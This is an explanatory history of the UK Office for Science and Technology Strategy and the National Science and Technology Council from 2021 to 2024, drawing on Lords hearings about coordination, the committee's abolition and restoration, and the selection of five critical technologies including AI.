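# The UK Office for Science and Technology Strategy and critical technologies policy, 2021 to 2026

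## Why the office was created and how it was meant to work, 2021 to spring 2022

The Office for Science and Technology Strategy (OSTS) was a small unit in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the British Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Boris Johnson's government announced it in June 2021 together with the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a committee of ministers for which OSTS would act as secretariat and strategy team. Its job was to get the many departments involved in science and technology to work towards the same priorities. In February 2023 the office became part of a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which a month later named five critical technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). That department lasted until July 2026, when AI strategy returned to the Cabinet Office.

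### Money and decisions before 2021

No single minister controlled British research and technology policy when the office began. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) held most of the science budget and passed it to the research councils and Innovate UK, which backs innovation in companies. Other departments paid for research in their own fields, according to the National Audit Office's *A Short Guide to the Government Office for Science* (2017). After that guide was published, the councils and Innovate UK merged into one public body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The government's total research and development budget for 2021–22 was £14.9 billion, and Johnson wanted £22 billion, according to RUSI's *The UK as a ‘Global Science Superpower’*, a commentary from a London defence think tank.

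Besides awarding grants, a government can help a technology by regulating, issuing visas, training people, screening foreign investment and buying goods and services. In 2021 these powers were also spread across different parts of government. The Ministry of Defence had its own science and technology strategy. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) ran the National Data Strategy and shared an Office for AI with BEIS. In March 2022 Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry *Delivering a UK science and technology strategy* (2022) that this division was the reason for the new office. He said UKRI and BEIS worked together well enough on research funding, but nobody connected that funding with the technology that the transport, housing or defence departments might need.

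His example was 5G, the mobile network standard. British universities did good research on it and officials knew it would matter, but the government never decided how much it cared where the finished equipment came from. He told a Royal Society audience that deployment came to depend largely on one company, and that the government then had to reconsider its decisions (Liz Wainwright, 2022, *How can the National Science and Technology Council ... direct S&T priorities?*).

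A Cabinet committee was supposed to close this gap. Its ministers can take collective decisions "that are binding across government", according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees*. An inter-ministerial group can coordinate and advise, but its conclusions are not binding. The Council for Science and Technology, an older body of outside experts with a similar name, can only advise the Prime Minister. A Cabinet committee's power to bind is real but insecure, because prime ministers create and abolish such committees at will and choose their members, as the Institute for Government's *Cabinet committees* explains. Former ministers have also told the institute that their committees mostly approved decisions others had already made.

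### From the Integrated Review to the announcement

The idea of a central unit came out of the UK government's March 2021 Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, *Global Britain in a competitive age*. Ministers put science and technology first among its objectives. They repeated an old diagnosis that public support for research often declined before anyone brought a product to market, and that the resulting ideas and intellectual property sometimes left the country. They wanted the state to choose its priorities more deliberately, with a rough scheme for deciding which technologies to own, which to develop with allies and which to obtain from others. They also promised new "horizon-scanning, assessment and policy capabilities within government", but did not say where these would sit.

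The office came out of an internal review by Andrew McCosh, a civil servant with a background in security. A year later he told the Lords committee, at a hearing of *Delivering a UK science and technology strategy* (2022), that questions of technological advantage had gone sometimes to domestic committees and sometimes to national security committees, and that no single committee had considered them consistently. He and colleagues across government concluded that it was worth bringing these questions together and tying them to long-term outcomes. People outside government told McCosh that they needed to know what the state wanted over the long term before they decided where to invest, and they often cited the net zero emissions target as a model. The public account of the review comes from McCosh and from Louise Dunsby, deputy director of the resulting office, who both have a stake in its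 conclusion.

By early summer the division of labour was clear. Clark (2021), writing as chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, had asked what powers the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which gives ministers independent scientific advice, would have to make other departments act on its findings. Vallance (2021) replied on 8 June in a letter titled *Critical and emerging technologies*, but listed no such powers. GO-Science would supply analysis, mainly to an "S&T Strategy Unit" at the centre of government. The unit would help ministers take strategic decisions, deal with departments and foreign partners, and monitor the government's collective progress. According to a footnote, its name was not yet settled.

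On 21 June 2021 Downing Street announced OSTS and the council. Johnson would chair the council, and Vallance would head the office in a new post, National Technology Adviser. Mathers (2021), in *Boris Johnson sets out plan to make UK ‘science superpower’*, reported that the office would first review the "technology bets" the country should back. Johnson wanted the whole of government to repeat the success of the Covid vaccine programme in other areas. RUSI's commentator doubted that the programme's approach would work elsewhere, since people cooperate more readily when a threat is immediate.

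The government announced the council in June 2021 but did not formally establish it as a Cabinet committee until October, when it also published its committee lists for the first time in almost a year. Later accounts often date the council from its announcement, as Guernsey Press' *Prime Minister scraps science policy body in cabinet shake-up* (2022) does. OSTS took a similar time to set up. *Building a science and technology superpower*, from the CBI, the main employers' organisation, places the office's start in late 2021.

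### How a decision was supposed to travel

Vallance (2022) set out a fixed sequence of steps for fellow civil servants in *UK's quest to be a global science superpower*. GO-Science would assess a technology and Britain's standing in it. OSTS would use the assessment to draw up options for ministers, and the NSTC would choose among them. Departments would then carry out the decision with their own staff and programmes, while OSTS tracked the effects.

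For the first step, GO-Science built a Technology and Science Insights team, which put economists, data analysts and intelligence analysts alongside its scientists. In a letter of June 2021, Vallance had planned for about 30 people and £3 million in extra funding. He wrote that they would use evidence from publications, patents, early investment, industrial activity and expert opinion. He wanted comparative figures because, as he told the Lords, people in Britain very often call the country world class at something without defining the term or offering any comparison. Because the assessors worked outside OSTS, the officials who proposed a priority would not also measure the country's strength in it.

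AI is an example of what the later steps would add. In 2021, BEIS and DCMS published a National AI Strategy with the help of their joint Office for AI. The strategy set out what the country should gain from AI, but much of what it called for was the responsibility of other departments. McCosh told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that OSTS would help turn it into a delivery plan stating what each department had to do, whether that was funding research, buying AI systems, regulating them or forming partnerships abroad. The council would agree the plan, which would commit every department, and OSTS would monitor progress and report back to the council. When Baroness Walmsley remarked that he had left out the education department, McCosh answered that he had named BEIS and DCMS only because they had written the strategy, and that every relevant department would help deliver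 it. The plan was still being prepared when he spoke.

The council had by then picked four areas of focus, which Vallance summarised as an environmentally sustainable and resilient country, leadership in health and life sciences, stronger security and defence, and a digital and data-driven economy. Baroness Brown of Cambridge, the member of the Lords who chaired the first hearing, told McCosh that such goals could apply to any country in western Europe, and she raised the point again with Vallance a week later. McCosh replied that the advantage would come from how well Britain pursued the goals. Vallance said that the four areas were policies ministers cared about and that technologies would be chosen under them, with engineering biology, AI and quantum technology as likely candidates. He acknowledged that other countries would be looking at the same technologies. Neither answer gave the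 Lords members a way to distinguish a British strategy from any other country's. In March 2022 the officials were still working out their criteria for choosing.

The tracking step was also incomplete. McCosh said the government did not yet have measures for its aim to be a "science superpower" by 2030. He said it first had to define its goals, and he expected a clear set of ten-year aims by the end of 2022.

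### The people and the posts

OSTS had about 20 staff for all this work in March 2022. McCosh planned for around 45 by the end of 2023, and Dunsby, an electrical engineer herself, wanted about a third of them to be secondees from outside the civil service. The early team included a secondee from the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Office for Talent, a unit for attracting skilled people to Britain, had also moved into OSTS.

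McCosh ran the office day to day as its director-general. He was also deputy National Technology Adviser and deputy national security adviser for science and technology, which made him a member of both groups that his review had found working separately. Vallance became National Technology Adviser, the top post, while remaining Government Chief Scientific Adviser. A chief scientific adviser tells ministers what the evidence shows on any subject, from epidemics to ageing, while the National Technology Adviser helps decide what the government should do for science and technology.

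James Wilsdon, a professor of research policy, warned at the Royal Society debate that one person holding both posts might appear to have a conflict of interest, since the second post could influence how the government spent money. According to Liz Wainwright's record, the discussion ended in agreement that different people should hold the posts in future. Vallance left the matter to ministers when the Lords raised it, and described himself as "double-hatting" while he set up the new role.

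The peers also asked whether the government had copied the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the American president. McCosh called the two offices analogous. He said the main difference was that the American office had no single Cabinet-level committee on technological advantage to which it could bring a strategy for decision. On this view, the council mattered more than the office, because only ministers acting together could commit departments to what the office's 20 officials proposed.

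### What belonged at the centre

Vallance told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that a matter should come to OSTS and the NSTC only if it did not sit within a single department and was significant enough to need a joint approach. Anything else should stay where it was, and the centre should send it back if it was passed up. He thought the real danger was that too much would be passed up to the centre.

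Government purchasing was his clearest example of something that passed. A young technology company benefits greatly from knowing that the state will probably buy its product, and Vallance cited Israel, which uses public contracts to create demand for work in cybersecurity, desalination, agriculture and defence. McCosh added that revenue from a contract attracts private investors more than a grant does. British departments spent about £300 billion a year on procurement, by his figure, but each bought for its own purposes and had no reason to consider what its orders could do for an industry.

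Baroness Brown recalled discussing the same idea almost 30 years earlier, with little result since. McCosh replied that the new element was a Cabinet committee that included the main spending departments. He also conceded that procurement teams tend to do what feels safe for them. This is the weak point in the example, because a committee can bind a department to a policy without changing what the department's buyers expect to happen to them if a risky purchase fails.

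The Vaccine Taskforce was another model that OSTS did not fully follow. Vallance listed seven reasons for the taskforce's success, including outside experts, a tolerance for risk, a measurable goal and one accountable leader with real power. He said the last was the hardest to reproduce because it meant giving one person the money for work that crossed departments. The OSTS design instead left programmes and responsibilities with departments. Vallance proposed that the council pick a couple of missions and try the taskforce method on them outside a crisis, but it had not chosen any by the time he gave evidence.

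### Research funding and the charge of bureaucracy

Core research was to stay outside the office's control. Under the Haldane principle, a long-standing British convention, researchers, not ministers, decide which research proposals deserve public money. McCosh said that the principle still applied "very strongly" and that core research was a matter for UKRI, its councils and academics. The NSTC would give general guidance on applied research, and UKRI and BEIS would turn that guidance into programmes. The guidance might become more direct as a technology came closer to use.

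Lord Krebs, a zoologist, pointed out that most important discoveries in fields such as health and climate had come from curiosity rather than strategic initiatives. The officials did not dispute this, and Vallance added that basic research needed protection because it is the easiest thing to cut, since nobody feels the loss for a decade or more. The boundary between OSTS and UKRI was less clear for applied research, much of which UKRI also funds. When Baroness Brown asked whether the two bodies shared a definition of applied research, GO-Science's director, Stuart Wainwright, said only that UKRI's definitions would lead.

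Krebs also raised a complaint that several peers shared, which was that the government was adding another office and another committee to a crowded field. He found it "slightly odd to set up more bureaucracy to figure out how to cut bureaucracy". McCosh accepted that a central function adds some overhead but said he aimed to make the whole process quicker and more decisive. Vallance argued that the complexity already existed because science was spread over so many departments, and that having one place to resolve shared questions would reduce it. When Walmsley asked him for a chart of all the bodies involved, he would commit only to the major ones, since mapping every group in Whitehall could be "a lifetime job". Lord Sarfraz found this remarkable in an office whose stated duties included aligning departments. Vallance's answer supports his claim that nobody had an overview, but it also means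 that OSTS had set out to coordinate a system it had not yet fully mapped.

Very little had happened by then that could settle the argument. The council had met once by late January 2022, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Meeting of FTSE 100 Companies with Andrew McCosh* (2022), and Vallance gave the same number on 22 March. He said that the thinking behind it had influenced the latest spending review, but that it was too early to point to results, and that he wanted the council to meet very often. By August, when the Lords committee published its report, the council had met three times, according to Times Higher Education's *UK science strategy ‘unclear and lacks focus’, peers warn*.

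McCosh had told the peers that the effort would fail if it was vulnerable to changes of government, and that he had permission to brief the opposition parties so that it might outlast the current one. He cited as a sign of commitment that the Prime Minister had established the council and chaired it. This dependence on the Prime Minister was also the council's main weakness, because the next one could abolish it without anyone else's approval.

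## Criticism, abolition and return, and the move into a new department, 2022 to 2023

Boris Johnson announced his resignation on 7 July 2022, as the House of Lords committee that had questioned McCosh and Vallance was finishing its inquiry. Since February the committee had heard from researchers, universities, start-ups, investors, research councils, civil servants and ministers, as its chair, Baroness Brown, later recalled in Parliament (Hansard, 2023). It judged OSTS and the NSTC less favourably than did the government scientists who had given evidence, who mostly wanted the new bodies to succeed and could name problems for them to solve.

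### What government scientists wanted from the office

Five departmental chief scientific advisers gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 April 2022. Two of them, on separate panels, used the example of position, navigation and timing, the signals used to locate cars and synchronise distant clocks. Dame Angela McLean of the Ministry of Defence said that every department depended on these signals, so none had emerged as the leader, and that the government had no fallback if it lost the current service. Paul Monks of BEIS said that no department had a large enough share of the problem to spend political capital on it. The example fits Vallance's test for what belonged at the centre better than most, because the problem was serious and no department had taken responsibility for it.

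Monks also told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that OSTS and the council should rank technologies by priority, because they could look across departments. The government's innovation strategy had listed seven key technologies without ranking them.

McLean's other reason was her hope that OSTS would build lasting links between the permanent officials. Chief scientific advisers already met every week and got on well, but most came from outside the civil service and did not stay long. Charlotte Watts, her counterpart at the Foreign Office, was more measured about what the office had added so far. Her department was drafting an international technology strategy with DCMS, and she said this might well have happened without OSTS. She expected the council to give the strategy political backing from other departments.

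Gideon Henderson, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, Defra, welcomed the bodies too, but warned that if OSTS simply put people from several departments in a room, they would talk and then go back to their departments without coordinating their work. He thought the office needed "enough teeth and enough authority", with senior people personally responsible for its projects, and that it should hold some of the funding. Under the OSTS design, however, departments kept the programmes and the money.

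Research Professional News' *Peers query departments' absence from science council* (2022) reported that Defra, Henderson's own department, had no permanent seat on the council, although a sustainable environment was one of the council's four areas of focus. The education department had no permanent seat either. Henderson did not mind, as he attended the parallel meeting of officials and understood that his Secretary of State would be invited when the subject required it.

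UKRI's chief executive, Dame Ottoline Leyser, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that a Cabinet-level anchor was "absolutely critical", since UKRI could fund research but could not change regulations. She described the system as a diamond, with OSTS and the council at the top, the departments in the middle and UKRI at the bottom, delivering for all of them. She was less sure that the council could choose between technologies, and thought it too early to judge. She observed that as soon as ministers say they will not do something, everyone who works on it protests.

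Lord Browne of Madingley, a former oil executive who co-chaired the Council for Science and Technology, appeared beside her. He had been a founding director of UKRI and remembered being frustrated that nobody could connect its work with the rest of government. He thought the new arrangement looked "pretty good" but complained that business still had little connection with it. When Baroness Manningham-Buller asked whether government was now properly joined up, he said it was too early to tell. Neither witness was quite neutral, because both sat on the Council, whose recommendations, according to Baroness Brown, had led to the new bodies.

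### The report of August 2022

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published its report, *"Science and technology superpower": more than a slogan?*, on 4 August. The committee welcomed the creation of OSTS and the council. But it warned that without clearer remits, the two bodies would add another layer of bureaucracy to a crowded field (*Unfocused science and technology strategy risks “science superpower” becoming an empty slogan*, 2022). Baroness Brown said it was often unclear who was accountable for a policy, and especially for delivering it. The trade news service Research Professional News reported from the full text that the council had met only three times, and that OSTS had published nothing of substance and had not revealed what it intended to do.

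Publications are an imperfect measure of the office's work, because a secretariat to a Cabinet committee writes for ministers and most of what it writes stays confidential. But McCosh had justified the office partly by saying that investors needed to know what the state wanted over the long term, and a strategy they could not read did not help them. Business witnesses also told the peers that they did not feel involved in drawing up the strategy.

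The committee asked for measurable targets in chosen areas, a plan for reaching them and an independent body to check progress. It also wanted the next Prime Minister to chair the council regularly and a science minister to sit in the Cabinet. The post of science minister had been vacant since George Freeman resigned on 7 July.

### Dropped, downgraded and restored

Liz Truss became Prime Minister on 6 September 2022. On 23 September her government published a new list of Cabinet committees that omitted the NSTC. According to Guernsey Press, she had cut the number of committees from 20 to six, also removing the National Space Council and the Covid-19 committees, and chaired three herself, compared with Johnson's 11. This looks more like a general reduction in committees than a judgement on science policy. Truss was familiar with the council, having sat on it as Foreign Secretary. Senior figures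 in research were disappointed, according to Research Professional News' *UK scrapping cabinet science committee is disappointing* (2022).

The government brought back the council under the same name on 12 October. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kwasi Kwarteng, would chair it, with the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, as deputy, according to the government's announcement, *New National Science and Technology Council established*. In it, the government promised an "ambitious" strategy but did not mention a change in the council's status. The same day, the new science minister, Nusrat Ghani, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the revived council was an inter-ministerial group. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said that a Cabinet committee can "take decisions", while an inter-ministerial group "can advise". Ghani replied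 that the council would follow the same principles as before, and that she, her Secretary of State and the Chancellor would all attend, according to Times Higher Education's *Kwarteng-led UK science council downgraded to advisory body* (2022).

In a written answer of 1 November, Baroness Neville-Rolfe explained that when an inter-ministerial group deals with something that needs collective agreement, ministers must still obtain that agreement through a Cabinet committee or by writing to one another (UK Parliament, *National Science and Technology Council*, 2022). Suppose OSTS had drafted a plan for AI that required the education department to pay for training. Under Johnson's arrangement, the council could have approved it with the same authority as the full Cabinet. Under Truss's, the same ministers could have supported the plan but would then have had to seek approval elsewhere, which would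 have given a reluctant department a second chance to object. The government could still make such decisions, but it no longer had a single place where ministers could both discuss science and technology and settle the matter.

Kwarteng's council did have an advantage in being chaired by the Chancellor, who controls public spending. A plan with the Chancellor's support is more likely to get money. Richard Jones, a physicist and innovation policy professor at Manchester, later told the Lords committee that success in science policy "comes down to the Treasury". There was no time to find out whether having the Chancellor as chair would make up for the council's weaker powers, because Truss dismissed Kwarteng two days after the announcement and announced her own resignation six days after that.

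Rishi Sunak succeeded Liz Truss on 25 October. In another written parliamentary answer, on 2 November, a minister still described the council as an inter-ministerial group. Sunak, who had sat on Johnson's council as Chancellor, chaired it from 3 November. The council also regained its status as a Cabinet committee, and with it the power to bind departments. The interruption had lasted just under six weeks, including nearly three with no council of any kind.

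### What OSTS did in the meantime

OSTS continued after the committee it had been set up to serve was abolished. The clearest account of its work in this period comes from Sarah Main, executive director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, an advocacy group. She told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 7 February 2023 that OSTS and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser had spent much of the past year identifying ten major challenges Britain had to address to become a science superpower. She said they had consulted widely and that one of the ten was public procurement. She called the work comprehensive and valuable, but believed it had not been published.

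Main did not date the stages of this work, but the year she described includes the autumn of 2022, so the office probably kept preparing a strategy while it had no Cabinet committee to approve one. It did miss a deadline. Baroness Brown said at the same hearing that her committee had hoped to learn by the end of 2022 what OSTS thought a science superpower was, and was still waiting. Such an office can consult and draft without a committee, but it needs ministers to choose between its options, and Britain had three prime ministers between early September and late October 2022.

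The government published the Science and Technology Framework a month after Main spoke. It also had ten strands, including procurement, which suggests that it grew out of the unpublished list.

### The move into a new department

While Main and two other professors were giving evidence, news arrived that Sunak had split up BEIS and created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with Michelle Donelan as its Secretary of State. DSIT combined the science and innovation work of BEIS with the digital work of DCMS, and OSTS joined it from the Cabinet Office.

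The argument for the department was that it would give science its own representative in the Cabinet. Until then, research had usually been the responsibility of a junior minister under a Secretary of State who also covered energy and business. The Lords committee had asked for a Cabinet-level minister six months earlier, and all three witnesses welcomed the news. Viscount Stansgate later asked Vallance, who had by then left government, whether such arrangements would have helped when he started, and Vallance said yes. The merger also brought the people who funded AI research closer to those who wrote digital policy. Linking the two groups had previously required a joint office between two departments.

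None of the witnesses thought a new department would be enough. Graeme Reid, a professor of research policy at University College London, had just listed the powers affecting science that were held elsewhere in government: immigration at the Home Office, overseas aid at the Foreign Office, foreign investment at the trade department, tax at the revenue service and regional development at the levelling-up department. Almost all of these powers stayed where they were. Unless the new department improved coordination, Reid said, "we have just fiddled around with government". Main added that reorganising departments takes time and effort, and she hoped it would not distract officials from the strategy.

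In the Cabinet Office, OSTS could mediate between BEIS, Defence and the other departments without working for any of them. After the move to DSIT, it answered to a minister who controlled most of the research budget and would often be a party to disputes, so other departments had more reason to treat its proposals as DSIT's. The move also gave more weight to Henderson's worry that the office might not be central enough. For example, the Cabinet Office still led on using government purchasing to encourage innovation, and the policy needed large budgets such as the defence budget to have much effect. OSTS now had to influence both from outside.

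Staying at the centre of government was also risky, because the office's influence there depended on the Prime Minister's interest, which could disappear quickly, as it had under Truss. A Secretary of State for science would at least work on science full time.

### The government's reply and the Lords debate

The UK government's *Government response to “Science and technology superpower”* (2023) came out on 6 March, seven months after the peers' report and on the same day as the framework. Baroness Walmsley told the House of Lords in June that ministers had used it to announce that Britain had already reached its target of spending 2.4% of national income on research and development. The Office for National Statistics had helped them by raising its estimate of current spending from 1.7% to 2.4%, largely because its earlier figures had missed research by smaller companies. Main had pointed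 out in February that the revision did not reflect any change in the economy itself.

Ministers also refused to let foreign researchers pay the health charge on their visas in annual instalments, saying it would be too much work for the Home Office and the health service. Several peers objected that visa costs were driving away the people the science strategy was meant to attract. The council existed to settle such conflicts between departments, but this one remained unresolved after DSIT was created.

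The peers debated their report on 7 June 2023. Baroness Brown was more positive than she had been the previous August. She welcomed the new department and said the framework did much to define the government's aims, but she insisted that coordination through the council would still be critical. She also asked what had happened to OSTS. Walmsley understood that the Secretary of State would decide the office's remit, and asked when the government would publish it and how the office would work with the council. Lord Clement-Jones, speaking for the Liberal Democrats, said peers still did not really know the priorities of either body.

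Viscount Camrose, a junior minister at DSIT, answered Brown's question in one sentence, saying OSTS had been "integrated" into the department. He did not say in that answer whether it would keep its name, who would lead it or whether it would still act as the council's secretariat. He said the council would remain a Cabinet committee chaired by the Prime Minister. Stansgate had asked how often it met and how often Sunak attended. According to Hansard, Camrose replied that by long-standing convention governments do not disclose how often Cabinet committees meet. Fifteen months earlier, Vallance had told the Lords committee how often the council met, and the peers had used the number of meetings as one of their main measures of whether it was working.

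## How five critical technologies were chosen and what followed, 2023 to mid-2024

A month after OSTS moved into DSIT, ministers announced which technologies they wanted Britain to concentrate on until 2030. In DSIT's *The UK Science and Technology Framework (March 2023)* (2023), a policy paper of 6 March, they named five critical technologies:

- artificial intelligence, meaning machines that do work that normally takes human intelligence, especially if they learn from data how to do it
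- engineering biology, the use of engineering principles to design biological systems
- future telecommunications, the next versions of the networks that carry data and communications, such as 6G
- semiconductors, the electronic materials at the heart of computer chips
- quantum technologies, devices that use quantum mechanics to do things conventional machines cannot

According to UKRI's *Tomorrow's technologies*, the NSTC set these priorities, as McCosh and Vallance had planned.

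### Eight criteria and no published weights

DSIT wrote that it had assessed more than 50 technologies against eight criteria, which it named but did not define. The first four were sustainable environment, health and life sciences, digital economy, and national security and defence. They presumably measured how much a technology could contribute to each area. "International comparison" suggests how Britain compared with other countries, and "foundational" suggests that other technologies depend on the one being assessed. "Market potential" must mean the business a technology could generate. The last criterion, "threats and resilience", probably covered both hostile uses of a technology and the damage from losing access to it.

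The first four criteria repeat the policy areas set for OSTS by early 2022. The Government Office for Science's *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024) confirms that this was deliberate. GO-Science recruited 60 experts from government, business and universities, about 15 for each area. They took part in a modified Delphi exercise, in which people answer anonymously, see how the group answered and then reconsider their answers.

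The importance of a new material to the nation's health, for example, is hard to judge directly, so the team added a step between technologies and goals. The experts listed practical capabilities that each goal would require, such as providing effective health care in people's homes whatever their income. They scored each capability from 1 (not directly relevant) to 5 (essential), then met in workshops to discuss and rescore the ones they had disagreed on most. This produced a final list of 68 capabilities. A technology's final position would depend on how much it was judged to contribute to each capability, but GO-Science did not explain in its account how those judgements were made.

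The other four criteria probably came from OSTS. In March 2022 McCosh told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that his strategy team was drafting criteria under three broad headings: how Britain was doing relative to other countries, what outcomes the government wanted, and what potential or risk a technology carried. International comparison fits the first heading, the four policy areas fit the second, and the remaining three criteria fit the third. No document from the time links the final list to McCosh's draft, so this is an inference from how closely the two match.

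DSIT did not publish the scores or the weight each criterion carried in the total. The weights alone can decide the result. In the following invented example, two technologies receive scores out of ten on two of the criteria.

| Invented example | Market potential | Threats and resilience | Total if market potential counts for 70% | Total if threats and resilience counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
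| Technology A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Technology B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

The government would choose Technology A if it cared mainly about business and Technology B if it cared mainly about security, without anyone changing their assessment of either technology.

Something similar happened in a real ranking two years earlier. BEIS's *Methodology to Identify Emerging Technologies with UK Commercialisation Potential* (2021) ranked 37 fields by the strength of British research and development, then repeated the exercise with different weights. Agricultural technology came 11th at first, but 5th when every measure counted equally and 27th when private funding and patents counted for more. BEIS still considered the ranking stable, because few fields crossed the cut-off at 25th place.

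Daniel Rathbone of the Campaign for Science and Engineering welcomed the 2023 list because, unlike earlier ones, it came with a rationale (Rathbone (2023), in *The Science and Technology Framework*). The 2021 exercise seems to contradict this. BEIS had published its measures, weights and rankings, so an outsider could see why agricultural technology did well or badly. DSIT published only the names of its eight criteria, so nobody outside government could use them to check why it had chosen semiconductors over robotics. DSIT also wrote only that the assessment had "informed" the choice, which left ministers free to depart from it.

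### A decade of lists

Governments had been drawing up lists like this since 2012. In *Identifying the technologies that will be key to the UK's future*, Willetts recalls launching the first, the Eight Great Technologies, as science minister. They were big data, satellites, robotics, synthetic biology, regenerative medicine, agricultural science, advanced materials and energy storage. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical technologies*, each had to represent an important scientific advance in a field where Britain had a distinctive strength and commercial opportunities were emerging. Ten years later Willetts thought the list had held up well, though he was judging his own work. He conceded that quantum technology had not quite registered with him at the time and that self-driving cars and new batteries had taken longer than he expected.

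In 2017 the Industrial Strategy shifted the focus of government policy from technologies to problems. It set four Grand Challenges (AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility and an ageing society) and aimed to fund whatever technologies would help to solve them. Willetts supports this approach for climate change, but he notes that the concept is flexible enough for people to relabel a technology such as AI as a challenge if funding goes to challenges.

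The 2021 Innovation Strategy returned to technologies and named seven broad families: engineering biology; genomics and the computer analysis of biological data; AI and computing; robotics; new materials and manufacturing methods; technologies for energy and the environment; and electronics, light-based devices and quantum devices.

That strategy drew on two separate exercises. Innovate UK identified the seven families, while BEIS grouped a longlist of 300 technologies that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan had compiled in 2018 into the 37 fields. Analysts ranked these fields for research and development, giving equal weight to public funding, private funding, research publications and patents. They then ranked the top 25 by commercial activity, basing 40% of the score on the number of companies, 30% on the amount of equity investment and 30% on the number of investment deals. AI came first,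 followed by cyber security and blockchain. BEIS stated that Innovate UK had identified the families independently and that BEIS compared the two sets of results afterwards, although the Royal Academy of Engineering describes the families as a grouping of these 25 fields.

The 2021 rankings alone would not have led to the five technologies chosen in 2023. Synthetic biology, AI and quantum computing made the top ten for research and development, but microelectronics came 24th and compound semiconductors 30th, and telecommunications was not among the 37 fields ranked. For commercial activity, quantum computing came 24th out of 25. BEIS measured research and business, whereas the 2023 criteria also covered defence, threats and resilience. The added criteria probably explain why semiconductors and telecommunications were chosen, since a country needs to be able to obtain chips and trust its network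 equipment even if its own companies earn little from them.

The government already had another list, drawn up for security reasons, of 17 sensitive areas ranging from AI, quantum technologies and synthetic biology to transport and suppliers to the emergency services. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, investors must tell the government about certain acquisitions of companies in these areas, so that ministers can examine the deals and intervene. The list shows where a foreign owner might be dangerous rather than where public support would do most good. Willetts nevertheless saw both lists as part of the same shift. He wrote that security and defence experts had set up and staffed the NSTC, and that their influence had overcome an old suspicion of industrial strategy. An entrepreneur had once asked him why the security services were sure his technology was important enough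 to keep Chinese investors out, while the Treasury and BEIS doubted that anyone could tell whether it deserved British public support.

### What dropped out

The five technologies did not include robotics, advanced materials or energy technology, which had all appeared in some form in the earlier lists. Space and agricultural science had already disappeared from the lists after the Eight Great Technologies, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering.

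DSIT did not publish the names of the unsuccessful candidates, but a chart by the Government Office for Science probably shows most of them. It arranges emerging technologies in a hierarchy and marks about 40 entries with a star, labelled in the key as "S&T Framework Technologies 2022". All five chosen technologies have stars, as do robotics, drones, wind and solar energy, new kinds of battery, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion.

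The chart also suggests a reason, besides weighting, why materials and energy did badly. AI and quantum technology each have a single star for the whole field, while advanced materials has separate stars for alloys, composites, superconductors, metamaterials and several others, but none for the field as a whole. Renewable energy is split in the same way. If officials assessed the starred entries one by one, they could have considered all the uses of a broad field such as AI together, but judged advanced composites separately from other materials. The Government Office for Science later acknowledged in *Helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025) that technologies at the same level of its hierarchy are not all equal in size or importance.

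The technologies that dropped out kept some support. Green industries were among five growth sectors that the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had named in January 2023. Advanced robotics, advanced materials and energy also remained among the 17 sensitive areas, so the government could still block the sale of a robotics company, for example, on security grounds.

### Own, collaborate or access

The government still had to decide how much of each chosen technology Britain needed to have at home. DSIT said it would use the Integrated Review's "own-collaborate-access" scheme as a guide to this when it drew up a plan for each technology.

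Vallance had explained the scheme to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in March 2022. To own a technology, he said, a country supports everything from basic research to public purchasing. If it is good at only some parts, it can collaborate with countries that have the rest. If it lacks the resources or the scientific base, it can still arrange access in case the technology becomes important. His example of access was OneWeb, a satellite communications company in which the British government had invested. Britain did not have the technology, he said, but wanted to be able to use it.

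Lord Sarfraz pointed out that OneWeb had relied on Russian rockets. This exposes a weakness of access, which is that the supplier may itself depend on other suppliers. Vallance did not take up the point and turned to other examples, including Britain's vaccine industry, which had dwindled before the pandemic. He did not believe anyone had decided to let it dwindle, and called this "benign neglect". He saw the scheme as a way to make ministers take such decisions consciously.

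Louise Dunsby of OSTS had warned the same House of Lords Science and Technology Committee a week earlier not to expect too much from the own-collaborate-access framework. She said OSTS was not building a tool that would automatically sort technologies into "own", "collaborate" or "access". She found "own" especially hard to define, since it might mean controlling one part of a supply chain that other countries rely on. The options also overlap, because a country that owns one part of a technology will usually need partners or suppliers for the rest.

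Vallance agreed about the overlap but said that if ministers chose only to access a technology, they should stop investing in it in other ways, or they would spread the money too thinly. Helping ministers decide where to stop investing is the most useful thing the scheme could do for a country with a limited budget, but that requires the kind of definite answer Dunsby did not expect from it.

The later plans for semiconductors and telecommunications were closer to Dunsby's description. In both, Britain would try to own a part of the technology and collaborate on much of the rest. For semiconductors, the government decided to concentrate on research, chip design and compound semiconductors, and signed partnerships with the United States, Japan and South Korea. In telecommunications, it wanted British firms to lead in valuable niches, and it formed a coalition with Australia, Canada, Japan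 and the United States.

### What critical status brought

Identifying critical technologies was the first of ten strands in the framework. The other nine were means of helping them:

- publicising British strengths
- investing in research and development
- training and attracting skilled people
- financing companies
- government purchasing
- international partnerships
- physical and digital infrastructure
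- regulation and technical standards
- a more innovative public sector

DSIT led six of the ten strands. The education department led on skills, the Treasury on finance, the Cabinet Office on purchasing and the Foreign Office on international work. Each lead department had to have an action plan by summer 2023, and the NSTC would oversee them all. In a single line, DSIT described OSTS as the team that would drive progress on the framework across government. It also said that the council was meeting monthly. Three months later, Viscount Camrose told the Lords that governments do not disclose such information.

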